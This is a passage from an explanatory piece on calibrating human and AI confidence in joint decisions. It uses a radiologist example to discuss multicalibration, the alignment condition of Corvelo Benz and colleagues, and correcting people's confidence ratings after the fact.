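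Defenders of a tailored AI can reply that it can state its confidence honestly in more than one way. A calibrated figure is the success rate for some group of cases, and designers can choose the groups with the user in mind. Suppose the software puts the chance of a lesion at 30%. By the formula for independent errors, the actual chance is 56% if the radiologist is 75% sure of a lesion, but 33% if the radiologist is 53% sure. Software that knew the radiologist's rating could accurately display 56% in the first case and 33% in the second.

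Corvelo Benz and colleagues study this kind of fit, which they call alignment. They don't mean that the two parties' confidence becomes similar. If p and q are the person's and the AI's stated probabilities of a lesion, perfect alignment means that

P(lesion | p, q) ≤ P(lesion | p′, q′) whenever p ≤ p′ and q ≤ q′

In other words, a lesion never becomes less likely as the user and the AI both become more confident that there is one. Designers can move an AI toward this by calibrating its stated confidence separately for each level of the user's confidence, a technique called multicalibration.

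Alignment makes it easier to learn when to trust the AI. Without it, a learner facing four levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence would have to work out the best decision for each of 52 combinations. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cut-off in AI confidence for each of the four levels of human confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on data from two earlier human experiments. Algorithms that assumed alignment outperformed one that didn't in every task except guessing incomes from census data.

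This reply supports tailoring in general, but not the less confident AI. Whatever groups the designers choose, a calibrated AI's average confidence equals its accuracy, so an AI that is right 80% of the time must average 80% confidence. Lowering that average would make it miscalibrated. The software could instead show overconfident users only the AI's lower confidence figures, all of them accurate, but users who knew this rule would infer high confidence whenever a figure was missing.

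Convergence could also undo the fit. Multicalibration depends on the user's ratings keeping the meaning they had when the designers collected the data. If "75%" later comes to mean what "70%" used to mean, the displayed figures will be wrong until someone refits them.

### Correcting the person's ratings

Another approach corrects the person's confidence ratings afterward, without changing the AI's figures or the person's habits. Every so often, the radiologist reads scans without the software, and a program records how often they are right at each confidence level. The program then replaces each later rating with the success rate for that level. The checks have to continue after the radiologist starts using the AI, because an earlier record can't show how often they are right when they give a newly inflated rating of "87%".

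Consider again the radiologist who is right on 75% of clear scans and 53% of doubtful ones. Three possible changes in the ratings would have the following results, if the checks contained enough scans:

| Change in ratings | Rating on clear scans | Rating on doubtful scans | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift of 12 points | 87% | 65% | 75% and 53% |
| A fifth of the way toward 80% | 76% | 58% | 75% and 53% |
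| Collapse | 80% | 80% | 64% and 64% |

The correction completely fixes the uniform shift and the partial move toward the AI's confidence, because clear and doubtful scans still get different ratings. If the ratings collapse to 80% for every scan, the program can only return the overall success rate of 64%. That figure is calibrated, but the radiologist can no longer use it to decide which answers to defend against an AI that is right 70% of the time.

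Nalisnick and colleagues' distinction between coarse and fine calibration explains why. A coarsely calibrated confidence rating is right on average across a large group of cases, while a finely calibrated one is right on average within each of many small groups. Relabeling ratings can change the number assigned to a group, but it can't separate cases that were given the same rating.

The correction also takes a lot of data. The program needs roughly 70 to 100 scans with known outcomes at one confidence level to estimate the success rate at that level to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. A shift of two points, like the one in the income experiment, would be far too small to detect from one person's accuracy. The program would mostly correct the overconfidence people had before they used the AI.

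The correction's effect probably depends on who applies it. Cau and Spano's participants saw a chart of their own accuracy at each confidence level, and those who then worked alone were just as overconfident as before. A program can apply the same information even if people don't change how they rate themselves.

To recover from a collapse, the program would need information besides the ratings, such as scan features that predict when the radiologist will struggle. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested assistance based on estimates of how likely the person and the AI were each to be right. In cases the study classed as conflicts, people did better when they saw these estimates than when they saw only the AI's confidence (p = 0.002). Such estimates could restore the difference between clear and doubtful scans, but only where the program can detect what makes a scan hard for that radiologist.
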